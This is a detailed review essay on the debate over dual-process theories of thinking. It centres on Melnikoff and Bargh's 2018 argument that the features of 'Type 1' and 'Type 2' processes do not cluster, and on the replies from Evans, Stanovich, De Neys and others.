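# Melnikoff and Bargh's "The Mythical Number Two" and the dispute over whether mental processes come in two types

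## The two types of thinking and the objections raised before 2018

Dual-process theories in psychology explain thinking or behaviour by two kinds of mental process. On the usual account, one kind is fast, effortless and unconscious, and the other is slow, effortful and conscious. Psychologists have used such theories to explain errors of reasoning, snap judgements about other people and the effects of persuasion. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh, both at Yale University, published "The Mythical Number Two", in which they denied that mental processes come in these two kinds. They accepted that some processes are unconscious and that some take effort, but objected that nobody had shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability go together in two clusters. They restated this objection in a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018).

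If the features of each type of thinking occur together, a researcher who measures one of them can infer the rest, so an answer given in half a second must also have been effortless, unintended and hard to suppress. Otherwise, the researcher needs separate evidence for each feature.

Dividing thinking into two types seems natural in ordinary cases. A traveller in a railway station hears someone call her name and turns her head. She did not decide to listen for it, and hearing it took no effort. She then has to work out whether the 9.40, with a change of trains, will get her home before the direct 10.05. This takes time, she is aware of doing it, and she may have to start again if a stranger interrupts her with a question. Psychologists call the first kind of process Type 1, or intuitive, and the second Type 2, or reflective. "System 1" and "System 2" are popular names for much the same contrast.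 Comparing the trains also occupies the traveller's working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information while they think.

Theorists have attributed many more features to the two types than this example shows. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013), two of the leading dual-process theorists of reasoning, collected the features that authors most often claim. They regard most of these features as typical rather than essential. A selection follows.

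| Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Parallel (many operations at once) | Serial (one step at a time) |
| Associative | Rule-based |
| Tied to context | Abstract |
| Biased answers | Correct answers by the relevant norm |
| Unrelated to cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

### Where the lists came from

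Such a table grew out of two-part distinctions that psychologists in separate fields proposed from the 1970s on, often without reading one another. It did not come from examining a large sample of mental processes and recording which properties turned up together. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin contrasted automatic with controlled attention. Shelly Chaiken, who studied persuasion, contrasted "heuristic" processing, in which people judge a message by a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise, with "systematic" processing, in which they weigh the arguments. Arthur Reber contrasted implicit with explicit learning. Evans, who worked on deductive reasoning, contrasted heuristic with analytic thought.

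Later authors looked for what these proposals had in common and lined them up in two columns. Stanovich introduced the generic labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 to avoid favoring any one theory. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) listed fourteen such pairs of labels and twenty-two contrasting attributes drawn from the literature, among them evolutionary age, links with language and dependence on general intelligence. He warned readers not to conclude from the columns that there were just two systems, or just two kinds of theory. Each of the original theorists had usually argued for only a few of the contrasts, and the full list appeared only when later authors combined the theories.

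Evans and Stanovich later described this as the origin of the "received view", their term for the view that all the attributes necessarily occur together. They wrote that it arose inadvertently from attempts to group the theories, including some of their own, and that the search for a family resemblance "seemed a good idea at the time".

Grouping the theories in columns hid some disagreements between them. Chaiken's heuristic processing is in the same column as Schneider and Shiffrin's automatic processing. Yet Wegner and Bargh, in a 1998 handbook chapter on control and automaticity, pointed out that even the less effortful route in Chaiken's model is partly intentional and strategic, and that Chaiken never claimed it was autonomous, meaning that it runs by itself once triggered. The theories also use the word "automatic" differently. In research on attention and motor skill, it usually describes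 a process that was once deliberate and has become easy with practice. Evans uses it only to mean the opposite of "controlled", without assuming anything about how the process became automatic.

### Bargh's four senses of "automatic"

Bargh had argued since the 1980s that one of these bundles, automaticity, combines features that can occur separately. An automatic process runs without some or all of awareness, intention, effort and control. In the mid-1970s cognitive psychologists, notably Michael Posner and Charles Snyder in 1975 and Shiffrin and Schneider in 1977, had defined an automatic process as the opposite of a conscious one in every respect: unintended, outside awareness, undemanding of attention and impossible to stop once started. Under this definition, every process was either wholly automatic or wholly controlled.

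Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, replaced this single property with four. *Awareness* concerns whether the person is conscious of the process or of its influence. People can notice something without noticing how it affects them. In the bystander experiments of John Darley and Bibb Latané, for example, participants knew how many others were present but did not think that this had affected their decision to help. *Intention* concerns whether the process needs an act of will to start. *Efficiency* concerns how little attention the process uses, and so whether it can continue while the person is busy with something else. *Control* concerns whether the person can stop or alter the process once it has begun. Intention and control are easy to confuse in everyday speech, but a person may deliberately start a process that she cannot stop, or stop one that she did not mean to start.

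A process can be automatic in one of the four senses and not in another, and Bargh found such mixtures throughout the experimental literature. Many studies had shown that people form impressions of others, and explain others' behaviour by their character, even when a second task takes up their attention, which makes these judgements efficient. But Wegner and Bargh observed that the experimenters in all of those studies had told participants to form judgements, so the participants were doing it on purpose. Skilled drivers and typists likewise need little attention for the task but do not start it without meaning to. Patricia Devine's work on stereotypes showed a different mixture. In her experiments, a cue related to a stereotyped group brought the stereotype to mind whether or not people wanted it to, but people with enough motivation could keep from applying it when judging an individual.

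Even one of the experiments behind the all-or-none definition produced a process with features of both types. Shiffrin and Schneider had participants search displays for a target, such as a particular letter, among distracting items. At first, the search took longer when there were more items. After long practice in which the same items always served as targets, people found the target as quickly among sixteen items as among four or nine, which suggested they were scanning the whole display in parallel. This ability did not develop when an item was a target on some trials and a distracter on others. The practised search was highly efficient and needed no conscious guidance. But it was also intentional throughout, because participants were looking for the target the experimenter had assigned.

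Wegner and Bargh traced the confusion to two lines of research that had used one name for different things. Researchers studying perception before awareness had found influences that people neither intended nor noticed, while those studying skill had found performances that people began knowingly and then carried out with little attention. Both groups agreed on what conscious processing was like, and psychologists defined automatic processing as its opposite in every respect, although neither group had shown all the opposite qualities in a single process.

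Wegner and Bargh held that the features of conscious control belong together, and that a process must have all of them to count as consciously controlled. They thought the features of automaticity did not "hang together". They defined automaticity negatively, as the absence of at least one key quality of conscious control, so the term covered a loose family of processes. They were not wholly consistent about how loose, since elsewhere in the same chapter they wrote that all automatic processes are fast, efficient and able to run by themselves once started. Even so, Bargh in the 1990s still accepted conscious control as a coherent type of process, while in 2018 he and Melnikoff accepted neither type as coherent.

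### Keren and Schul's case against two systems

The most sustained attack before 2018 came from Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul. Their paper *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009) examined theories of reasoning, decision making and social cognition that posit two mental *systems*. This target is narrower than dual-process theory as a whole, because a theorist can hold that two kinds of process contribute to a judgement without saying anything about the mechanisms behind them. Two-system theories require two separate mechanisms in the mind, each with its own characteristic way of working. Keren and Schul set three tests for that claim. The features that distinguish the systems should be true dichotomies rather than matters of degree. The features should also be aligned, so that a process with one System 1 feature has the others as well. Finally, the systems should be isolable, meaning that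 one can work without the other.

Several of the usual features do badly on the first test. Response times run from a fraction of a second to several minutes without an obvious gap, and effort comes in degrees. A psychologist can always pick a cutoff and call everything below it fast, but the cutoff is the psychologist's choice and gives no reason to believe in two mechanisms.

A learner driver thinks about every gear change, but a year later she changes gear while holding a conversation. On a two-system theory, her gear changing began in System 2 and ended in System 1, so the theorist must explain when it moved and how System 1 acquired what System 2 had learned. Practice is gradual, so there is no obvious moment when the move happens. The features of the skill may also change at different rates, so for months her gear changing may fit neither type. Wegner and Bargh list several effects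 that repetition may have, including less monitoring, more efficiency, less flexibility and a weaker sense of control, and they note that a little conscious attention to a habit can turn it back into a controlled act.

Melnikoff and Bargh took up the second test, alignment, which Keren and Schul put in arithmetical form. If each feature has just two values, as the first test requires, a theory with *n* features allows 2ⁿ combinations. Two of these are pure, one with every System 1 value and one with every System 2 value. The other 2ⁿ − 2 are hybrids, which mix values from both systems, and a theorist who says there are exactly two kinds of process has to rule out all of them.

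| Features | Possible combinations | Pure | Hybrids to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 62 |

Three features, such as conscious or not, intended or not, and effortful or efficient, allow six hybrids. One is the conscious, intended and efficient process, which fits a good typist at work. For there to be only two types, all six hybrids must be ruled out, because even one that remained would be a third type. Keren and Schul's text has "five (out of six)" at this point, which is a slip. Correcting it makes the requirement slightly stricter but doesn't change the argument.

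Bargh's four features allow fourteen hybrids. Evans's twenty-two attributes would allow more than four million, but that figure is inflated because several of the attributes, such as unconscious and implicit, are nearly the same. The counts are a problem only for the claim that the features always occur together. Someone who claims that they merely tend to occur together can accept exceptions, and whether dual-process theorists need the stronger claim became a central issue in 2018.

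Keren and Schul offered two hybrids of their own. The first is the flexible pursuit of a goal of which the person is unaware. Social psychologists, Bargh among them, had reported that people could work towards such a goal and adjust their behaviour when circumstances changed. This combines unconsciousness, a System 1 feature, with flexibility, a System 2 feature, but the example depends on research that is now disputed. The second hybrid is emotion influenced by deliberate control. Two-system theorists usually assign emotion to System 1, and Evans thought it clearly belonged there. Yet a nervous passenger who reminds herself that turbulence is normal may feel her fear subside, in which case deliberate thought has partly shaped her emotion. A defender could answer that these are two processes, one acting on the other. But the same answer is available for almost any hybrid, and it requires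 an independent way of telling where one process stops and the next begins.

Strict alignment is also harder to establish than to refute, because one well-established hybrid is enough to refute it, while a researcher who wants to establish it has to show that hybrids do not occur at all. Keren and Schul stressed that failing to find a hybrid in a particular task does not show that it is impossible. If nobody in a reasoning experiment reaches an answer through a process that is both unconscious and rule-based, the problems may have been unfamiliar, the measure of awareness may have been crude, or the task may not have called for such a process, though another task might. Most experiments in the field compare two conditions on one or two features, so even a large number of them would leave most combinations of features unexamined.

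Isolability, the third test, may seem easier to meet, since experimenters often try to disable reflection and see what is left. In work that Wegner and Bargh describe, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants statements in an invented language and marked each as true or false. On some trials, a second task interrupted them. Participants later tended to remember interrupted false statements as true, while interruption did not impair their memory for true ones. Gilbert took this to mean that people accept an idea automatically and need attention to reject it. If he is right, acceptance can continue when rejection is disabled. But the interruption varied only attention, so the result bears on efficiency and does not show whether the acceptance was also unconscious or uncontrollable. Isolating reflection looks harder still, because Evans describes System 2 as depending on System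 1 for percepts and memories, and it is difficult to see what reflection could work on without them.

Keren and Schul also objected to how theorists arrive at the number two. They called the mistake the "not-the-liver" fallacy. The liver is a real organ with a definite function. Everything else in the body can be grouped under one heading, but that group is not a second organ, since the heart, the skin and the left knee have nothing in common except not being the liver. Similarly, a psychologist may have good grounds for believing in a mechanism of conscious, rule-governed thought without having grounds for treating everything else in the mind as a second mechanism.

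Dual-process theorists had come close to conceding this point. Evans doubted that all implicit processes belong to one system in any useful sense, since they include vision, conditioning, habits and parts of language, which have different evolutionary histories. He remarked that sceptics might see only one firm foundation for the various theories: "one conscious working memory system and everything else". Stanovich had begun to speak of an "autonomous set of systems". Bargh's negative definition of automaticity also suggests more than one system, because processes that share only the lack of something are unlikely to depend on a single mechanism.

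Keren and Schul concluded that two-system models "currently provide little scientific advance", and they asked for tighter definitions and more stringent tests. Evans and Stanovich objected that Keren and Schul had written as if every dual-process theorist believed in the same two systems. They themselves had already dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, partly because the words suggest exactly two mechanisms, and had gone back to speaking of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. A theorist who speaks of types avoids the objections about mechanisms but still faces the one about alignment, which is whether the features of each type go together.

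## Melnikoff and Bargh's case against the two types

In the April issue of the review journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued against what they call the dual-process typology. This is the belief that one type of mental process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, while the other is the opposite on all four counts. In August, in *The Insidious Number Two*, they reduced their argument to three premises: nobody has ever shown that the four features correlate with one another, there are good reasons to think that they are completely uncorrelated, and the features are also incoherent. They concluded that psychologists should abandon the typology.

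Melnikoff and Bargh describe the typology slightly differently in the two publications. In the abstract of the April article, they reject the assumption that psychological phenomena "can be partitioned into two types". A strict partition allows no exceptions. In the letter, they reject the assumption that the features correlate and so form two clusters, which allows many exceptions as long as the features tend to occur together. Evidence that disproves the partition may therefore not disprove the correlation.

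### The comparison with cars

Melnikoff and Bargh use cars to explain how the typology could seem so obvious and still be wrong. Cars are either convertibles or hard-tops, have manual or automatic transmission, run on petrol or electricity, and are foreign or domestic. Each division is sound, but nobody believes that there are only two kinds of car, foreign petrol convertibles with manual gearboxes and domestic electric hard-tops with automatic ones. Anyone can see other combinations on the street. A literary scholar at Cambridge quotes the passage at length in a blog post, *Two Systems? and Summer Shut-Down*.

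A psychologist may be right that some processes are conscious and others are not, and that some take effort and others do not, but wrong to treat these as a single division. Evidence for each division is easy to mistake for evidence that the two coincide. For example, a study showing that people can judge a face while busy with another task supports the division between efficient and inefficient processes, but it doesn't show whether the efficient ones are unconscious.

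The comparison works well against the idea of two kinds overall, but less well against correlation, because some features of cars do go together. Hardly any electric cars have a manual gearbox, since an electric motor pulls well across a wide range of speeds and does not need multiple gears. A buyer who knows that a car is electric can predict its transmission with near certainty, though she learns little about its roof. Mental processes, like cars, could have some strongly correlated features without coming in two kinds.

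The Cambridge blogger found the comparison both helpful and unhelpful, for a different reason. Knowing whether a car is electric does not establish how clean it is, but it can still be informative, and the same is probably true of distinctions between minds. Melnikoff and Bargh could accept this, since they object to treating several distinctions as one.

### The missing evidence for correlation

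The four features form the typology's two clusters only if all six pairs of features correlate. Conscious processes, for example, would have to be intentional, controllable and inefficient more often than unconscious ones. Researchers could establish these correlations only by measuring all four features in a wide range of processes. According to Melnikoff and Bargh's letter, nobody has shown that the features correlate.

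If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, psychologists are not yet justified in inferring one feature of a mental process from another. But the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the features are unrelated, and a single good survey of processes could settle the question either way.

### From hybrid processes to no correlation

To support the much stronger claim that the features are "completely uncorrelated", Melnikoff and Bargh appeal to hybrid processes. In the article's summary points, they state that very few processes fit either category and that most mix Type 1 and Type 2 features. They also set out to provide "the largest list of counter-stereotypic exemplars ever compiled". The term "counter-stereotypic exemplar" comes from research on prejudice, where it means a person who does not fit the stereotype of her group. Melnikoff and Bargh treat the typology as a stereotype about mental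 processes and ask what it would take for people to give it up.

Their targets include the contrast between fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, and the theory that explicit and implicit memory belong to separate systems. Explicit memory is conscious recollection. Implicit memory affects behaviour, as when someone identifies a blurred word more easily because she saw it earlier, whether or not she remembers seeing it. Against the memory theory, they cite David Shanks and Christopher Berry, who in 2012 reviewed tests of formal models of memory and doubted that the two kinds need separate systems. The review is a good reason to be wary of one prominent two-system theory, but it is weaker evidence about the typology, because two memory tasks could depend on one system and still differ in how conscious or effortful they are.

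One well-established hybrid is enough to refute a strict partition, as Keren and Schul had already pointed out. A long list drawn from many areas of psychology also makes the hybrids hard to dismiss as oddities. Even so, the features could correlate even if most processes are hybrids.

Suppose mental processes do come in two equally common types, but each of a process's four features matches its type only with probability *q*, independently of the other three. The correlation between any two features is then (2*q* − 1)². A process is pure if all four features match its type or none do, so the share of hybrids is 1 − *q*⁴ − (1 − *q*)⁴.

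| Chance that a feature matches its type | Correlation between any two features | Share of processes that are hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 59% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 34% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

When each feature matches its process's type 80% of the time, most processes are hybrids, even though every pair of features is moderately correlated. When the features are entirely unrelated, about one process in eight is still pure by chance. To show that the correlation is zero, Melnikoff and Bargh would need to show that pure processes are no more common than they would be by chance. A list of counterexamples compiled by looking for exceptions can't show how common pure processes are, however long it is. Their hybrids refute the claim that every process fits one of the two types, but the size of the correlation remains unknown.

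### What the feature words mean

The argument so far rests on the assumption that each feature is a single property that a process has or lacks. Melnikoff and Bargh reject that assumption when they call the features incoherent. This charge is easiest to understand through the work of Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer, whom they list among earlier critics of the typology.

In *Automaticity* (2006), Moors and De Houwer analysed control in terms of goals. A person controls a process when she has a goal about it and that goal brings about the result she wants. But she may want to start the process, change it, stop it or prevent it from starting, and she may succeed at one of these and fail at another. Someone with a tune stuck in her head did not choose to start it and cannot stop it, but she may be able to slow it down or skip to the chorus. Whether the tune is "controllable" depends on which of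 these goals a psychologist has in mind.

On this analysis, intention is one form of control, since a person who does something intentionally starts it because she has the goal of doing so. If researchers count starting a process as part of control, intention and control go together partly by definition. Bargh's 1994 usage removes that overlap by reserving "control" for stopping or altering a process already under way. The correlation between the two features therefore depends partly on how researchers define them.

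Moors and De Houwer divided consciousness in a similar way. A person may be aware of what triggered a process, the process itself, its output, or the output's effect on what she does next. Someone who dislikes a new colleague may be aware of the colleague and the dislike, but not know that the dislike came from the colleague's resemblance to an old teacher.

These ambiguities affect what psychologists count as a hybrid. In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a written word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. In a 2012 experiment, Blais and colleagues found that participants adapted to how often word and ink conflicted, and that awareness of this proportion made no significant difference. The adaptation seems to combine control, a Type 2 feature, with lack of consciousness, a Type 1 feature. But nobody asked the participants to adapt, and they may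 have had no goal of doing so. If control requires a goal, the experimenters would have to show that participants had an unconscious one before calling the adaptation controlled.

"Incoherent" seems too strong a word for this problem. A term with four meanings is ambiguous, and researchers can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. Moors and De Houwer argued that the features of automaticity are worth investigating separately only if they can be separated conceptually, and concluded that to a large extent they can. This supports the research programme that Melnikoff and Bargh recommend, but it fits poorly with their charge of incoherence.

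The charge of loose definition also fits badly with their claim that the features don't correlate. If "control" has no definite meaning, its correlation with consciousness has no definite value, so there is no more reason to say it is zero than any other number. If "control" has several definite meanings, there are several correlations, and someone who says they are all zero needs an argument for each. The weaker claim, that nobody has shown the features to correlate, avoids this problem. Loose definitions make it even less likely that past studies measured the same property under the same name.

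### Harm to research and policy

Melnikoff and Bargh think the typology is harmful. They call it "highly speculative and frequently misleading", and they write that the assumption behind it has the effect of "systematically thwarting scientific progress". This could easily happen if researchers measure one feature, label the process Type 1 and treat the other three features as known, so that nobody tests them. The studies of impression formation that Bargh had discussed in the 1990s suggest that this is a real danger. It is harder to say whether the damage is systematic, because the same two-type theories have also prompted thousands of experiments, including some that uncovered hybrids.

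Melnikoff and Bargh also worry that organisations outside psychology treat the typology as settled science. They cite 2015 reports in which the World Bank and the Institute of Medicine, an American health advisory body, endorsed the distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh say these reports urged decision makers and medical practitioners around the world to rely on Type 2 thinking.

If the four features do not go together, it is unclear what a doctor should do when advised to "use Type 2 thinking". She might take longer over a diagnosis, make a greater effort, try to become aware of what is influencing her, or deliberately question her first impression. One of these may help where another does not, and without further evidence there is no reason to expect that doing one will lead to the others. For example, a doctor can deliberate for ten minutes without noticing that the patient's manner has affected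 her judgement.

Nick Chater, a psychologist who works on behavioural policy, discussed the practical side in a commentary, *Is the Type 1/Type 2 Distinction Important for Behavioral Policy?* (2018), published in the same journal a month after the article. How much the distinction matters depends on how a government uses it. Suppose a government enrols workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out, and a trial shows that more of them end up saving. That result stands whether the workers stayed in the scheme unconsciously, effortlessly or after much thought. The distinction matters more when officials have no trial to go on and choose a measure because a theory implies that people are in "Type 1 mode". They are then inferring the rest of a type's features from one of them, and that inference lacks support.

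### Studying each feature separately

Melnikoff and Bargh propose that psychologists drop the two labels as a framework and investigate each feature on its own, which they expect to be "more profitable". Psychologists already have methods for this. An experimenter can test efficiency by giving participants a second task and seeing whether performance suffers. She can test intention by comparing people who were told to do something with people who were not, control by asking participants to stop or change what they are doing, and awareness by asking what they noticed. She then reports her findings on only the features she measured. To follow Moors and De Houwer's distinctions, she would also have to say which form of control she tested and what her participants were or were not aware of.

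This takes longer than timing a response and assigning a label, but it doesn't require assuming that the features are completely uncorrelated. Psychologists who measured them separately in enough processes could discover a correlation if there is one. Even a moderate correlation, though, would do little to justify the old practice of inferring the other features from one. In the calculation above, with a correlation of 0.36 between every pair, a researcher who inferred one feature from another would be wrong about a third of the time. If she inferred all three remaining features from one, she would be wrong in almost six cases out of ten.

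## Whether a dual-process theory needs its features to go together

The dual-process theorists Evans and Stanovich answered the argument from hybrids in 2013, five years before Melnikoff and Bargh made it. They granted that the features usually assigned to each type of process often do not occur together. But they replied that this damages a theory only if it treats every feature as necessary, and theirs treats very few that way.

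On their account, a Type 2 process requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from what one believes. The traveller comparing trains has to imagine missing a connection without believing that she has missed it. A Type 1 process does not require working memory and is autonomous, so it runs whenever its trigger appears. These features define the two types. Speed, awareness, bias and the rest are typical correlates, which a process can lack without changing type. Stanovich and Toplak (2012), in *Defining Features versus Incidental Correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 Processing*, had already made this distinction, complaining that critics mistook "long lists of descriptive terms" for a theory.

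Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who were among the critics Evans and Stanovich had in mind, argued in 2011 that if six features always occurred together, only two of the 64 possible combinations would ever appear. Evans and Stanovich called this a straw man. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had not named a theorist who predicted it, and Evans and Stanovich doubted that any psychological theory could meet such a standard.

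The label is only partly fair, because in the same article Evans and Stanovich say that a number of supporters share the "received view", on which the features necessarily occur together. They can reject that view, but they cannot claim that the critics invented it. Their own record is good, though. In 1990 Stanovich had pointed out that researchers on reading were conflating three properties of automatic processes: being obligatory, using no mental resources and escaping conscious attention. Bargh's paper on the four horsemen made much the same point four years later.

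Evans and Stanovich thought there was "a clear basis for predicting a strongly correlated set of features", as long as people did not treat those features as defining the two types of process.

### The exchange of letters in 2018

In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that a dual-process theory does not need the four features to go together, because it "could be based on a single dichotomy". They did not try to show that the features do go together. They also complained that Melnikoff and Bargh had not tied the typology to any specific theory and had ignored recent work that rejects the long list of features. They therefore considered the critique largely irrelevant to current research.

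Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that hardly any other advocates of dual-process theory agreed. The five had acknowledged that researchers, policy experts and some dual-process theorists assume that the features align or correlate. Melnikoff and Bargh wrote that, at worst, they had criticised assumptions that most, but not all, people in the field hold. This seems right, and it matters for the advice that organisations such as the World Bank give, but it does not make the critique an objection to Evans and Stanovich.

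A separate argument in the letter, headed "A Dual-Process Theory without Correlated Features Is Not a Theory", is aimed at the five themselves. Theories have to make predictions, and Melnikoff and Bargh could not see how anyone could derive one from a defining feature that doesn't correlate with any others. If researchers can't infer anything about a process's speed, effort, controllability or likelihood of error from its type, then sorting processes into types is pointless.

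Melnikoff and Bargh also quoted their opponents. Bence Bago and De Neys wrote in 2017 that Type 1 processing "is fast, autonomous, does not require working memory, operates unconsciously". Pennycook and his co-authors reported in 2015 the common view that Type 1 processes are intuitive, fast and autonomous, while Type 2 processes are reflective, slow and demanding. Evans and Stanovich rejected the received view in a 2013 article, but even there they wrote that autonomous processes tend to be rapid and associative. Melnikoff and Bargh concluded that their opponents perpetuate the typology in practice despite rejecting it in principle.

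A theorist who bases the distinction on one feature could claim to be studying features one at a time, as Melnikoff and Bargh recommend. Defenders could also reply that mentioning the features that correlate with it does not make them part of the definition.

That reply would answer some of the quotations but not all of them. A sentence about what autonomous processes tend to be like is a claim about correlation, which Evans and Stanovich had made openly. But the sentence from Bago and De Neys has no "tends to", so a reader who didn't know the later distinction would think speed and unconsciousness were as much a part of Type 1 processing as autonomy is. The quotations also make it hard to maintain that correlation between features is irrelevant to current research, since the researchers keep using it to describe what they study.

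Much of the exchange turns on three different claims about the features.

| Claim | Melnikoff and Bargh | The five defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The features always occur together | Deny it | Deny it |
| The features tend to occur together | Say that nobody has shown it | Say that a dual-process theory does not require it, though two of them expect it for some features |
| The features are unrelated | Say there are good reasons to assume it | Do not assert it |

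Nobody in the exchange defends perfect alignment, so hybrids alone cannot settle the dispute. Melnikoff and Bargh's argument about predictions works only against someone who accepts the claim in the last row. The defenders had said that a theory need not *assume* correlated features, and Melnikoff and Bargh treated this as though the defenders' theory had no correlated features. A biologist can define birds by descent rather than flight and still expect most birds to fly.

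### One defining feature or several

The rejoinder did not address a difficulty in the defenders' position. A theory that divides processes by a single feature doesn't require any features to go together, but Evans and Stanovich define each type by two. If autonomy and independence from working memory are different properties, there are four possible kinds of process, and the theory is correct only if two of them don't exist.

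| | Does not require working memory | Requires working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Type 1 | Should be empty |
| Not autonomous | Should be empty | Type 2 |

This is perfect alignment on a small scale, and some processes may belong in the two cells that should be empty. A worry about money may start unbidden during an exam and take up working memory that the student needs for the questions. Skilled typing takes little working memory but does not start by itself. Evans and Stanovich could divide each case into two processes, such as an intrusive thought and the brooding that follows, but this raises the same difficulty as it did for emotion under deliberate control.

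Evans and Stanovich could also reply that there is only one feature. They write that autonomous processes do not need controlled attention, and that this is "another way of saying" that such processes make minimal demands on working memory. If the two descriptions mean the same thing, there are no combinations of features to rule out. But Evans and Stanovich also say that an autonomous process *must* run when its trigger appears. That claim is about what starts and stops a process, and the typist example shows that this is a different matter from how much working memory the process uses.

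Type 2 has the same problem. Evans defines it by the use of working memory, while Stanovich stresses decoupling. In their joint article they call the definitions compatible, partly because people with a large working memory capacity also tend to score well on tests of general intelligence, which Stanovich links to decoupling. A correlation between people cannot show that every *process* that uses working memory also involves decoupling. Someone who repeats a telephone number until she finds a pen is using working memory, but she does not seem to be supposing anything. Evans and Stanovich hold that decoupling is a key feature of all working memory tasks. This is an empirical claim that two features go together, so it needs the kind of evidence that Melnikoff and Bargh ask for.

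Keeping only one feature would avoid all this, but the defenders have not agreed on which one. Nadurak (2021) collected their proposals in *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*. Working memory is an awkward dividing line. Keren objected that processes rely on it to different degrees, and Thompson and Ian Newman have written that all processes need some of it. Pennycook thinks autonomy is enough. Thompson welcomed autonomy as the defining feature of Type 1 and considered using control to define Type 2, but decided against it because Type 2 thinking can begin automatically, as when a person meets someone bizarrely dressed in the mail room and starts to wonder why. Evans later found autonomy too broad, since visual perception is autonomous too, and added a feeling of rightness to the definition of Type 1. Type 1 then has two defining features,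 which again raises the question of whether they always go together.

Nadurak proposes conscious control as the feature that separates the two types. He applies it to single acts of connecting two pieces of information, because a longer chain of reasoning may contain acts of both kinds. Most people connect "twice two" with "four" without having to work it out, but they do have to work out that 2 × 22,341 is 44,682. An act either involves conscious control or does not, so no act can belong to both types.

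This is a proper dichotomy, but it has drawbacks. Conscious control combines two of Melnikoff and Bargh's four features, and an act that has only one of them goes into Type 1. Nadurak accepts this for pulling one's hand away from a hot object, an act he thinks parts of the brain control outside consciousness. His Type 1 therefore contains everything that is not consciously controlled, and Keren and Schul's remark about the liver applies to it, because its members need have nothing else in common. He also concedes that conscious control comes in degrees and that small amounts may be almost impossible to detect.

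### Predictions from a single feature

Suppose the defenders settle on one feature, the use of working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh challenge them to say what follows from it.

Defining Type 2 processes by their dependence on working memory leads to many predictions, because psychologists know something about working memory apart from any theory of two types. It holds little at a time, so a process that depends on it has to take steps one after another, which makes it slow. A second task that occupies working memory should interfere with the process. People also differ reliably in working memory capacity, and those with more of it should do better on problems that need it. Evans and Stanovich explain several of the usual correlates of Type 2 thinking in this way. These predictions come from combining the definition with a theory of working memory, so they are not part of the definition itself.

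The mechanism also gives reason to expect exceptions. In the Wason selection task, a standard test of reasoning, participants see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 would break the rule. About one person in ten gets it right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The few who succeed tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. But in 1998 Stanovich and Richard West found that this link largely disappeared when they set the problem in certain realistic situations. Evans and Stanovich say their theories predict this, because everyday knowledge leads people to the right answer with little effort, so a large working memory gives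 no advantage.

They treat the link between intuition and error similarly. Type 1 processes mostly give good answers where people have had long practice with useful cues, so the correlation with error is modest there. The correlation can be high where the familiar cues are missing, or where someone has arranged them to exploit quick judgements, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Researchers cannot tell from a list of features which result to expect.

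To test predictions of this kind, a researcher has to establish how much working memory the task uses by a separate method, such as a second task, before she checks whether performance correlates with ability. Otherwise she could explain a correlation by saying that the task needed Type 2 thinking, and the lack of one by saying that Type 1 was enough.

When commentators in 2013 said that the slimmed-down account had become untestable, Evans and Stanovich replied in *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing* that the critics were confusing the general framework with models of particular tasks. In their view, only the models make falsifiable predictions, and treating many features as mere correlates does not make them any harder to test. This is a reasonable description of how much of science works, but it means that when a model of the selection task fails, a dual-process theorist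 can replace the model and keep the two types. Kruglanski raised a related worry in *Only One?* (2013). The model that Evans and Stanovich favour, in which a quick Type 1 answer stands unless Type 2 thinking intervenes, seemed to him much like the single-process theory they oppose.

The predictions also cover only some of the features in dispute. A limited working memory gives a reason to expect Type 2 processes to be slow and effortful, but much less reason to expect them to be conscious or intentional. Evans and Stanovich call the distinction between conscious and nonconscious processes highly problematic and say that both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects. Their theory therefore requires a few correlations but not the four-feature typology. A psychologist who adopts it still cannot conclude that an answer was unconscious because it was quick.

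### Whether evidence can settle the number of types

De Neys, one of the five signatories, soon lost interest in defending the distinction. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), he examined the dispute between theorists who think intuition and deliberation differ in kind and those who think they differ only in degree. He concluded that after at least thirty years of argument, no good evidence favours either side, and that an answer would be of no use to psychologists anyway because it would not tell them how the processes work.

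Part of his case concerns the defining features. Whether a stimulus triggers an autonomous response depends on what the person is doing at the time, since people ignore much that is irrelevant to their current task. Researchers also can't directly measure whether someone has run a mental simulation, so they measure correlates such as effort. This is a difficulty for the position De Neys had endorsed in 2018. A theorist may define Type 2 by simulation and treat effort as only a correlate, but if she can detect simulation only by the effort it takes, her experiments depend on the correlation between them.

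In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey agreed with De Neys about the debate as psychologists had framed it, but thought he shouldn't have given it up. She proposed asking whether thinking carries out one broad type of algorithm or two, where an algorithm is a definite procedure for getting from a problem to an answer. She would divide the two types at analytic engagement, the point at which the mind detects a conflict and commits extra resources to a problem. Type 1 processes would carry out their algorithms before that point and Type 2 processes after it.

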